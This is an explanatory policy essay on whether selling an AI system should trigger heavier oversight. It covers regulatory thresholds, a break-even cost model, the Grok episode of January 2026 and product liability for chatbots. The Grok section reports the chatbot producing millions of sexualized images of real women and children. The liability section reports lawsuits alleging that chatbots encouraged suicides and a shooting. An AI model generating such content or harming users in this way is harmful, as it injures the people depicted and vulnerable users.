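# Should commercialization trigger heavier oversight of AI systems?

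## What a regulatory trigger is and what counts as commercialization

A regulatory trigger is the event or measurement that makes a legal duty begin. Most fields of law rely on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives two American examples. The Federal Reserve applies heightened scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some of the record-keeping required by federal labor law. Since 2023 legislators have been looking for comparable triggers for artificial intelligence (AI), and AI companies have been writing their own into voluntary safety policies. An obvious candidate is a commercial trigger, under which a developer could experiment with few obligations and would take on more once it began to sell.

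Suppose a company finishes training a large language model in January. Only its own engineers use it until April, when the company opens it to the public for free as a "research preview". In September the company drops the label and starts selling subscriptions. The model has not changed since January. When should the company have had to publish a safety plan, admit an auditor, or ask for permission?

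There is an argument for each date. In January the model may already have been working with access to the company's servers, and outsiders knew nothing about it. In April people outside the company first used it, and some of them may have been malicious. By September the company had money to pay for compliance, and customers had begun to depend on the product.

Real releases are less tidy. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is especially good at finding software vulnerabilities, to a restricted group as a "gated research preview". It charged $25 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $125 per million output tokens, but provided $100 million in credits to offset the charges. In June, Anthropic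 released Fable 5, its first model of that class for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for Fable 5, less than half the price of the research preview.

### Three meanings of commercialization

In the plainest sense, a developer commercializes a system when it starts charging for it. The word can also refer to growth, in which case a tool with forty paying customers is barely commercialized compared with one that has forty million. It can also mean a change of status from research preview (a release the developer labels experimental or unfinished) to general availability, where the company offers a finished and supported product.

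These steps can happen at different times and in any order. Mythos Preview had a price while it was still a preview with few customers. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022 as a free research preview, had a huge number of users before it had a paid tier. Meta lets anyone download its Llama 3.3 model, so most of that model's users pay Meta nothing, even though it is well past the experimental stage. A statute that used the word "commercialization" without defining it would cover these systems at different moments, or miss some of them, depending on how it was read. EU law uses a related concept, "placing on the market," which covers both free and paid supply.

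The three meanings would also work differently as regulatory triggers. Charging starts on a specific date. Growth has no natural threshold, so someone has to set one. The developer decides whether to label a system a preview and can keep the label for as long as it likes.

### Models, systems and deployment

Lawyers and engineers have not settled on a line between a model and a system. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) define the model as its source code and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They count everything beyond that, such as the interface and the calls to other software, as the system. The same model can be part of a free chatbot, a paid service for programmers, and an internal coding agent with far wider permissions, although only one of these systems has a price.

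The developer is the company that trains the model. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, such as a hospital that runs a chatbot built on another company's model. AI companies use "deploy" more loosely, to mean putting a model to any use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it, and external deployment as making it available to customers or the public. According to the paper, AI rules inherited the assumption from product law that duties begin when a product enters the market, because products cause harm when outside users use them.

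The date deployment begins depends on how it is defined. California's SB 53, the first US state law on the safety of the most advanced models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding handovers mainly for development or evaluation. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also counts internal use as deployment. For the company in the example, deployment begins in April under California's definition and in January under ARI's.

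Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate that a single Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 of them in a week. The US state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. At that rate, about 10,000 such chips would take a year to perform that many. Other governments use different definitions and terms. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists "dual-use foundation models", from a since-rescinded US executive order, and the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and warns that the terms are not synonyms.

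### The parts of a trigger

Bommasani and colleagues describe the core of a trigger as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value, called the threshold, and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. A working trigger also needs a date on which it takes effect, a party that it binds and a duty that it imposes, so two laws with the same threshold can still differ in all three.

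SB 53 contains two kinds of trigger. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Supplying the model triggers this duty, and the definition of deployment doesn't include payment. Other duties depend on the developer's size. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of frontier models. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

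A trigger based on supply applies at each release but not between releases, while one based on company size applies all year and covers even what the company never releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer the second approach and support it by comparing banks with drug makers. In most circumstances, nothing a drug maker does later makes a drug that has left the factory more dangerous, so regulating drug by drug makes sense. A bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which is why much financial regulation applies to the institution. They think AI developers resemble banks because stolen research secrets or a saboteur on the staff can endanger every model the company runs. The comparison is persuasive for large companies with many models in service, but less so for a small company with one dangerous model,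 which a trigger based on size would miss.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause uses a company's spending as the trigger, while California's uses revenue. A company that has spent heavily and sold little could therefore meet the first trigger but not the second.

| Trigger | What it measures | Threshold | When it takes effect | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, by supply | Making a new frontier model available to a third party | None beyond the act | Before or at release | Every frontier developer | Transparency report |
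| SB 53, by size | Revenue of the developer and its affiliates | $500 million | The year after revenue passes the line | Large frontier developers | Published framework, summaries of internal-use risk |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Spending on advanced AI research and development | $1 billion a year | The year in which the developer plans to pass the line, or the year after it has | Any person or company | Left open |
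| ARI's blueprint | Training compute, and spending on training | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in the past year | Once both conditions hold, possibly during training | Frontier developers | Federal minimum standards, government examination |

A regulatory power can also have hardly any of these parts. ARI complains that the Trump administration has been "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer in that position cannot tell beforehand whether it is covered or what would lift the restriction.

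### Baseline duties and heavier ones

Whether a trigger is good enough depends on the duties it sets off. The lightest common duties are forms of disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and finds that all of them include a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks. Many also include incident reports. SB 53 gives every frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These duties take staff time and cause some embarrassment, but the company can carry on without anyone's permission.

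An outside audit is heavier because someone independent of the developer checks the work. Legislators in California and New York put mandatory third-party evaluation into their bills and then removed it, while Illinois kept it in S.B. 315, according to CSIS. Prior approval is heavier still, because the developer may not release a model until an authority agrees. After Mythos appeared, the White House considered some form of government review before release, but in June 2026 it settled for a voluntary arrangement. ARI's blueprint proposes oversight slightly lighter than licensing. Government examiners would inspect each covered developer, and senior officials could order a halt to development or use in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court.

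Jurisdictions assign these duties to different tiers. The EU requires technical documentation and a copyright policy for every general-purpose model, but incident reporting only for models in the upper tier. California, by contrast, requires incident reports from all frontier developers, but published frameworks only from the large ones. New York's RAISE Act will also have two tiers when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

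A trigger has to be more precise when it imposes a heavier duty. Little is wasted if a crude trigger makes a harmless company publish a framework, but under prior approval the same error keeps a harmless product off the market. Heim and Koessler therefore want training compute used only as an initial filter, with safeguards chosen after closer study of the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar approach, in which compute identifies models of potential concern and a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability found by testing) can trigger additional safety measures.

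### Where commercial triggers fit among thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four classes. Developer-level thresholds measure the company, for example by its number of employees. US workplace-safety rules, for instance, partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. Cost-level thresholds measure the money or compute that went into the model, much as the Clean Air Act requires permits from plants that emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants. Model-level thresholds measure the model's own properties, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. The legal limit on lead in children's products is a similar threshold. Impact-level thresholds measure reach, as the EU's Digital Services Act already does with its special rules for platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users.

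Commercialization spans more than one of these classes. Revenue is a developer-level measure, while the number of paying customers is an impact-level one. Charging for the first time and dropping the preview label fit none of the classes, because they are acts rather than quantities that can be compared with a threshold. An objection to one commercial trigger may therefore not apply to the others.

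The report warns most sharply about developer-level triggers, because generic measures of company size can miss small firms with influential models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and capture large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. Three months later, California still enacted a revenue threshold in SB 53. The law avoids the second problem by applying the threshold only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so a supermarket chain experimenting with chatbots is not covered. But a small developer with a powerful model is still exempt from the framework duty. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

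Bommasani and colleagues recommend, as a starting point, matching the threshold to the purpose of the rule. Regulators would exempt firms by headcount or revenue to spare startups, test for a dangerous ability to prevent its misuse, and look at how widely people use a model to guard against widespread disruption. By that standard, no one can judge a commercial trigger until its purpose is stated.

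### Five tests for a trigger

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute usable in regulation, and Bommasani and colleagues add practical considerations for thresholds in general. Together, these give five tests that apply to any trigger, commercial or not.

A regulatory trigger should cover systems that are more dangerous, on the whole, than those it leaves out. It will never do this perfectly, because risk mostly varies by degrees, while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. Even the popular threshold of 10^26 operations is a rough proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research has found models above it to be especially likely to cause catastrophe.

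Outsiders should be able to tell whether the trigger has been met. When regulated companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many decide that it does not. Bommasani and colleagues cite widespread "null compliance" of this kind with an earlier New York AI rule. Outsiders can easily check a public price list, but internal use is hard for them to observe because, as Kwon and Casper note, it produces none of the user reports and press coverage that follow a release.

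Triggers also differ in when they can be measured. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns a model's test results only after development and its number of users only after release. A customer count is therefore a poor trigger for a rule about handling training data, because training is over by the time customers can be counted.

The trigger should also be hard to avoid, or at least hard to avoid without giving something up. A developer that cuts training compute to stay below a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which removes some of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that a trigger that depends on discovering dangerous properties would reward companies for not looking for them. If a trigger exempts previews, a developer can avoid it with very little sacrifice by keeping a "preview" label on a finished product.

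Finally, the cost of compliance should fall on those who can afford it. Revenue seems to meet this test better than the others, and the California legislature had the same test in mind when it wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

The tests conflict. Heim and Koessler concede that measured capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute but much harder to measure, so a regulator who wants accuracy has to accept more delay and dispute. California law requires the state's Department of Technology to weigh some of these tests. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The criteria, reproduced on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, favor definitions that are simple, that a company can apply early, and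 that outsiders can verify. The criteria do not mention how easily a company could avoid falling under a definition.

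## What payment tells a regulator about risk

Supporters of a commercial trigger can have several reasons for it. Sales put a system in front of more people, and customers come to rely on what they buy. Revenue pays for compliance, though pursuing it may tempt a company to skimp on testing. Outsiders can also see and date a sale, and the seller learns something about who the user is from a card payment. These claims variously concern the harm a system does, the cost of a rule, and how easy the rule is to apply, so a regulator can accept one and reject the rest.

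### Exposure, reliance and the means to comply

The most developed argument comes from law and economics and predates AI regulation. In *Does Size Matter?* (2004), Bradford examined whether exemptions for small businesses and small transactions are efficient. Part of the cost of compliance is fixed, so firms of every size pay it, but large firms can spread it over more output. The benefits of regulation are harder to measure but generally grow in proportion to the size of the firm or transaction. Below some size, the fixed cost exceeds the benefit, and society is better off exempting the firm. Bradford reached the same result for nonlinear costs and benefits. This reasoning also supports tiered rules, with lighter duties for small firms.

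This argument covers both exposure and the means to comply, but it is about size, and sales matter only as a convenient measure of it. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 treated compute and revenue together as marks of "the most powerful and expensive models". Training compute indicates something about a model's power and expense, but revenue measures how much the company sells. A laboratory can raise billions from investors, enough to pay for any audit, before it sells anything.

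Payment is decent evidence that someone relies on a product, since companies seldom keep paying for software they don't use, and a hospital that has built a paid model into its records system can't easily do without it. A regulator can't infer much from a lack of payment, though, because a student who takes medical advice from a free chatbot may rely on it as heavily as any subscriber. Reliance is also mainly a reason to protect customers, which is partly a task of product liability law, but many of the people an AI system could harm have never used it.

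### A break-even number of users

A simple model shows when revenue is a good stand-in for exposure. Suppose a duty, such as a yearly audit, costs a fixed amount F plus c per user each year, and averts harm worth a per user. With N users, the net gain is N(a − c) − F per year. If a exceeds c, the duty is worth imposing once N passes the break-even point of F/(a − c). If c is at least as large as a, no number of users is enough.

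With invented values of $5 million for F, $0.60 for a and $0.10 for c, each user adds $0.50 of net benefit, and the duty breaks even at 10 million users. The exposure is the same whether those users bring in $2.4 billion a year at $240 each, $20 million at $2 each, or nothing because the service is free and carries no advertising.

Revenue therefore measures exposure only among products with similar prices. Suppose a law imposed this duty on single-product companies once their revenue reached $500 million, the figure California uses. It would cover the $240 service at about 2.1 million users, when the duty would still cost nearly $4 million a year more than it is worth. The $2 service would stay exempt until it had 250 million users, by which time the duty would be worth $120 million a year.

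The model also assumes that every user is equally exposed to harm, whichever company serves them. But Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, argues that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, both because they are exempt and because the exemption draws harmful activity to them. He cites China's decision to shut down small businesses that polluted water far out of proportion to their size. If the duty averted $5.10 of harm per user at a small, careless AI developer, the break-even number of users would fall from 10 million to 1 million.

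In the simple model, a larger fixed cost always raises the break-even point, but Kaplow finds that once firms respond to an exemption, higher regulatory costs need not favor a higher one. A firm's incentive to cut output and become exempt can be too weak as well as too strong. Evidence on whether companies hold themselves below thresholds comes from other fields, where firms bunch just under them.

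### Harm that does not grow with users

Some dangers exist before a system has any users. For instance, thieves could steal the weights of an unreleased model and use the model to attack a power grid. If the yearly probability of such a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and the loss would be $1 trillion, the expected loss is $100 million a year. A duty that removes a tenth of the risk averts $10 million a year, twice the fixed cost in the example, even if the system has no users.

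For this kind of risk, a commercial trigger imposes the duty too late. But this result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the probability is 1 in 20,000, the duty barely covers its cost when the developer has no users. If it is 1 in 40,000, the duty averts $2.5 million in expected harm a year, which is half its fixed cost, and the developer would need 5 million users to justify the rest. Regulators who worry about catastrophe therefore look for more direct evidence of danger, such as tests of a model's capabilities.

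Early duties can also cause losses beyond the cost of compliance. A developer may delay a useful product, or never start on it, and the public loses whatever it would have gained. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the May 2026 changes to the AI Act as part of a drive for competitiveness, with easier implementation for businesses. The simple model leaves this loss out. If the loss were $10 million a year, it would cancel the $10 million benefit from reducing catastrophic risk, and the break-even number would return to 10 million users.

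| Assumptions | Break-even users | Revenue at $240 each | Revenue at $2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, fixed cost $5 million | 10 million | $2.4 billion | $20 million |
| Fixed cost $100,000 | 200,000 | $48 million | $400,000 |
| Fixed cost $25 million | 50 million | $12 billion | $100 million |
| Original example, with catastrophic risk of 1 in 40,000 | 5 million | $1.2 billion | $10 million |
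| Original example, with catastrophic risk of 1 in 10,000 | None needed | $0 | $0 |
| The same 1 in 10,000 risk, with $10 million of lost innovation | 10 million | $2.4 billion | $20 million |

The rows with different fixed costs are based on the assumption that a cheap duty averts as much harm per user as an expensive one, which favors the cheap duty. Even so, they show why a published safety plan might be reasonable for a small company when a full audit would not be.

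The model also leaves out how people use a system. Harm depends on that use, and one determined criminal may do more damage than a million ordinary users. The model excludes the value of what a regulator learns from early reports, which may be worth having even when the first product turns out to be harmless. It also omits how costs and benefits are distributed. The developer pays most of the compliance cost, while the people spared harm may be strangers, so a duty can be good for society and still bankrupt a small firm. Revenue helps a regulator decide how to share that cost or how much help to offer, even if it is a poor measure of the danger.

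### Payment as a safeguard: Grok in January 2026

Payment can also work as a safeguard, since a subscriber usually gives the seller a name and card details. Elon Musk's company xAI tried this safeguard with its chatbot, Grok, which has a public account on his social network X. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph, and Grok posted the result there. X had introduced the image features for free, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

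*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. It conservatively estimates that 1.8 million contained sexualized imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated more than three million sexualized images of men, women or children. It extrapolated its figure of over 23,000 images of children from 101 found in a random sample of 20,000.

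X then limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date the change to January 8, while Bloomberg Law and Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, date the announcement to Friday, January 9. Time zones may explain the difference. According to Stieffatre, in *X’s restricting Grok AI to paying users “doesn’t change” fundamental issue*, X did not specify whether it was responding to European criticism. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that xAI made the change to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool.

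The change did not satisfy governments. On January 9 a spokesperson for the British prime minister said it merely turned a feature for creating unlawful images "into a premium service". The European Commission said the same day that "this doesn't change our fundamental issue", that users could generate illegal content at all. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11. The broadcaster DW reported that the Malaysian regulator had demanded effective safeguards and complained that the companies instead pointed to reporting tools for users. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12.

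On January 14, hours after California's attorney general announced his own investigation, X stopped relying on payment alone. It said it had added technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and it applied these measures to paying subscribers too. It also said it would block users from generating such images where they are illegal. Ofcom welcomed the new policy but continued its investigation.

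Conger and colleagues say the subscription requirement significantly reduced the number of images, and The Record's *Elon Musk's X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* reports that the abuse "had slowed but not stopped". But any rule that shuts out the vast majority of users, as this one did, will probably reduce the number of images, so the fall is weak evidence that the loss of anonymity deterred anyone. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photographs users had altered, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, objected that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. He also pointed out that identification helps only after someone has made the image.

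Critics also objected that the company was selling access to a harmful function. St. Clair called the change "a money grab", and the British charity Refuge urged the government to intervene where platforms let abuse persist or, worse, profit from it. The objection is strong for a tool for undressing strangers, because knowing the customer's name doesn't make the image any more acceptable. It is weaker for a function with both good and bad uses, such as finding software vulnerabilities, where a seller may have good reason to serve a security team and refuse an anonymous stranger. In that case the protection comes from checking who the customer is, which a seller could do without charging.

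The EU's later response did not depend on payment. *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) describes a provisional agreement of May 2026 that bans placing on the EU market any AI system intended to create non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems without reasonable safety measures to prevent the creation of such material, and either part can apply to a free tool. It took effect in the first week of December 2026.

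### Profit and the date of a sale

Grok also offers some evidence on whether profit tempts firms to neglect safety. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She cites reports that the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Many of those users paid nothing, and their number was more than eight times the break-even number in the invented example.

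If commercial pressure was to blame, it existed before X charged for the feature. On January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. A company can benefit from attention and a higher market value long before it earns subscription revenue, so oversight triggered by the first sale would come too late to counter that incentive. Selling can also make a company more careful, because a business customer may demand test results or buy elsewhere.

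X already had to assess and reduce risks under the Digital Services Act because of its size, whether or not its users paid, so the absence of a trigger was not the main problem. Vergnolle found that X had left Grok out of all three of its annual risk reports. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on January 26, and the case was still undecided in early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was also still open at its October 14 update, by which time Ofcom had narrowed it to the duties on illegal content.

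The last argument for a commercial trigger is that a sale is a visible event with a date. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete, for example as developers learn to get more from the same training compute. A first-sale trigger avoids this problem because it involves no number. A revenue threshold can still go out of date, because the same $500 million represents more users if prices fall.

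But even the date of a first sale can be hard to determine. When X limited the Grok account's image generation to paying subscribers, the standalone Grok app still let people generate pictures for free. The Washington Times (2026) found on January 15 that free users on X itself could still alter a picture by clicking its edit button. A law triggered by charging would have to specify whether it meant charging for the model, the app or an individual feature. X also began charging for image generation through the public account only after Grok had posted 4.4 million images in nine days.

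## Liability for paid and free AI products

US product liability law holds businesses to a stricter standard than private sellers. A business that sells a defective product owes compensation for the harm the defect causes, however careful the business was. Lawyers call this strict liability, or liability without proof of fault. If someone sells a used lawnmower to a neighbor and it hurts the neighbor, the neighbor usually has to prove negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care.

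State judges made most product liability law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes it in its Restatements, which courts can adopt or ignore. The first section of the 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts on product liability, which Open Casebook reproduces, imposes liability on anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products" who supplies a defective one.

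The words "otherwise distributing" cover products that nobody paid for. Section 20 of the Restatement applies them to businesses that lease products and to those that give products away to promote those products or some other commercial activity. A shampoo maker that mails free samples is therefore in the same position as one that sells bottles. In *Unlabeled Drug Samples and the Learned Intermediary*, Poser (2007) argues that drug companies should be liable for free samples. The obstacle was a rule that lets a drug maker warn the doctor instead of the patient, not the fact that the samples were free.

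A free chatbot fits the same description if its maker hopes users will subscribe later, or uses it to advertise the rest of the business. A student who posts a homemade model for others to try is closer to the man with the lawnmower. The Restatement's test is whether the supplier is in business, and a company can meet it before its first sale. OpenAI probably met it when it released its free research preview in 2022.

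### Whether a chatbot is a product

The requirement that an AI system be a "product" is a bigger obstacle to a strict liability claim than its price. Section 19 of the Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, plus other items, such as electricity, that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. It excludes services. A chatbot is intangible, runs on the company's servers and performs tasks at users' request, so a defendant can plausibly call it a service. Mannion (2020) considered a similar question, whether Defense Distributed, which published files for 3D-printing a pistol, could be liable under the Restatement to someone injured by a defect in the gun.

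Even under strict liability, a claimant who challenges a product's design may have to prove something close to negligence. The Restatement requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks. Most complaints about chatbots concern their design or warnings. Some states, including California, also let a claimant argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Still, the commercial trigger makes less difference in a design case than in a case about a manufacturing defect, such as a badly made bottle that explodes.

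Two judges in California have considered whether product liability law covers social media, which is free to its users, and neither based the decision on price. In October 2023 a state judge held that the platforms were not products, but let the families who had sued pursue negligence claims. A month later a federal judge examined the platforms' features one by one and let some of the product liability claims proceed.

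In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its messages. According to the complaint, Setzer had paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. The judge did not rely on those payments in deciding whether the app was a product. She considered them under a separate claim for unjust enrichment, which asks a company to give back a benefit it should not have kept. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never reached a jury and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

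In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought claims for strict liability and negligence. Their son had opened a paid ChatGPT account about three months before he died by suicide. They allege that GPT-4o was defectively designed, a claim that does not depend on his subscription, and the model was also available to free users. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms.

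Many more suits have followed. *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (MLex, 2025) describes seven filed in November 2025 on behalf of teenagers and adults, which allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts four more private injury suits, all filed in San Francisco on October 14, 2026. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that helped bring the four suits. California's courts have combined many of the group's earlier cases in a single coordinated proceeding.

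In some cases the injured people were not the ones using the chatbot. In September 2026, victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, filed 30 suits alleging that ChatGPT induced the shooter to attack, according to a Guardian report quoted by their lawyers at Edelson (2026). Whether the shooter had a paid subscription would make little difference to the people injured. In a similar case, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

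On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, so courts in nine states are due to consider many of the same claims at the same time. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The states cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ as an example. A parent who trusted such a rating was misled regardless of whether the child's account was free or paid, and a state suing over deception does not have to identify an injured subscriber. Consumer protection statutes generally require conduct in trade or commerce, but a large company's free product normally meets that requirement. Iowa has added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, an activity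 that need not involve customers.

### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and treats software as a product, whether it is stored on the user's device or runs on the supplier's servers. It counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers and makes them liable without proof of fault.

The directive covers whatever a company supplies as part of its business, even if users pay nothing, so a company's free chatbot is covered from the first day and remains covered if the company begins to charge. But under the directive, neither information nor the content of digital files is a product. A developer may therefore argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is only information, much as Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's messages were speech. Claimants can answer that the advice came from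 the software as it ran, and courts will have to decide.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Posting code in an open repository does not make it commercial, and supply by a non-profit usually doesn't either. The position changes if the supplier asks for a price, or for personal data that it uses for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. In that sense personal data is a form of payment. This test has a narrower role than the phrase suggests, though. It appears in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, and the recital is about open-source software. A company that promotes itself with a free proprietary chatbot is supplying it commercially even if it collects no data. (The AI Act has a separate test for open-source models that someone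 monetizes.)

It is unclear whether Meta's free Llama 3.3 would qualify for the exemption. Its license forbids some uses and requires the very largest companies to ask for permission, but the recital describes open-source licenses as ones that let anyone run, copy and change the software. Meta also has business reasons to give the model away. A court could refuse the exemption on either ground.

A developer can be liable for a system it has never released. The directive also applies when a company "puts into service" a product by using it commercially for the first time without marketing it, and its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone making a product for their own use. If a developer's internal agent deleted a stranger's family photographs, the stranger might have a claim.

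Only individuals can claim under the directive, whether or not they bought or used the product. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not qualify on their own. A woman whose photograph Grok had altered would have to show medically recognized harm to her mental health.

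The new rules will apply to products marketed after December 8, 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from December 9. Older products stay under the 1985 law, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification comes from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. A chatbot released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules the next time its developer changes it in a way that alters its risks.

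A directive works through national laws, which the member states have until December 9 to pass. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished by August (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Greece. The German parliament scheduled its vote for October 8 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it passed the law, which applies from December 9 and keeps the exemption for non-commercial open-source software. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot sue a private company under the directive alone and must rely on existing national law.

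| How the software reaches people | US, under the Restatement (Third) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells subscriptions to a chatbot | Strict liability if the chatbot is a product | Strict liability |
| A company offers the chatbot free to promote its business | The same | The same |
| A volunteer posts an open-source model | Negligence only | Exempt, though national negligence law may apply |
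| A company builds the volunteer's model into its own product | The company is strictly liable if the result is a product | The company is strictly liable, and the volunteer is not |
| A company uses its own system internally and injures an outsider | Mainly negligence | Possibly strict liability |

### Liability compared with oversight in advance

Liability may make a required audit or review at first sale unnecessary for common injuries to identifiable people, if developers expect to pay for enough of the harm they cause. In the invented example used earlier, a company with 20 million users would pay $7 million for a yearly audit that prevents $12 million of harm. The company would buy the audit voluntarily if it expected to compensate every victim in full. But if only half of that harm led to compensation, the audit would save the company $6 million, which is less than its price, so the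 company would not buy it voluntarily.

Whether people harmed by AI are compensated depends largely on what they can prove. Someone who took a chatbot's advice may have saved the conversation. The EU directive makes proof easier by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court must then presume it unless the company rebuts the presumption. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. These rules don't help people who can't identify a defendant, such as victims of a power grid attack who may never learn which model, if any, helped the attackers.

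A harder limit on liability is that some companies could never pay for all the harm they might do. Economists call these companies "judgment-proof." In the earlier example of catastrophic risk, a $5 million precaution lowers the yearly probability of a $1 trillion loss by 1 in 100,000, which is worth $10 million a year to society. The precaution pays for itself only if the company expects to lose at least $500 billion in a catastrophe. A company worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution is worth $200,000 a year to its owners. Even a company able to pay the full trillion would decline the precaution if victims had only a one in four chance of proving the cause, because it would save just $2.5 million a year.

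The directive forbids contracts and national laws that cap a company's liability to an injured person, but an insolvent company will still pay little. Member states may set up funds to compensate victims of insolvent companies, but these funds give developers no reason to be careful unless developers pay into them according to their risk.

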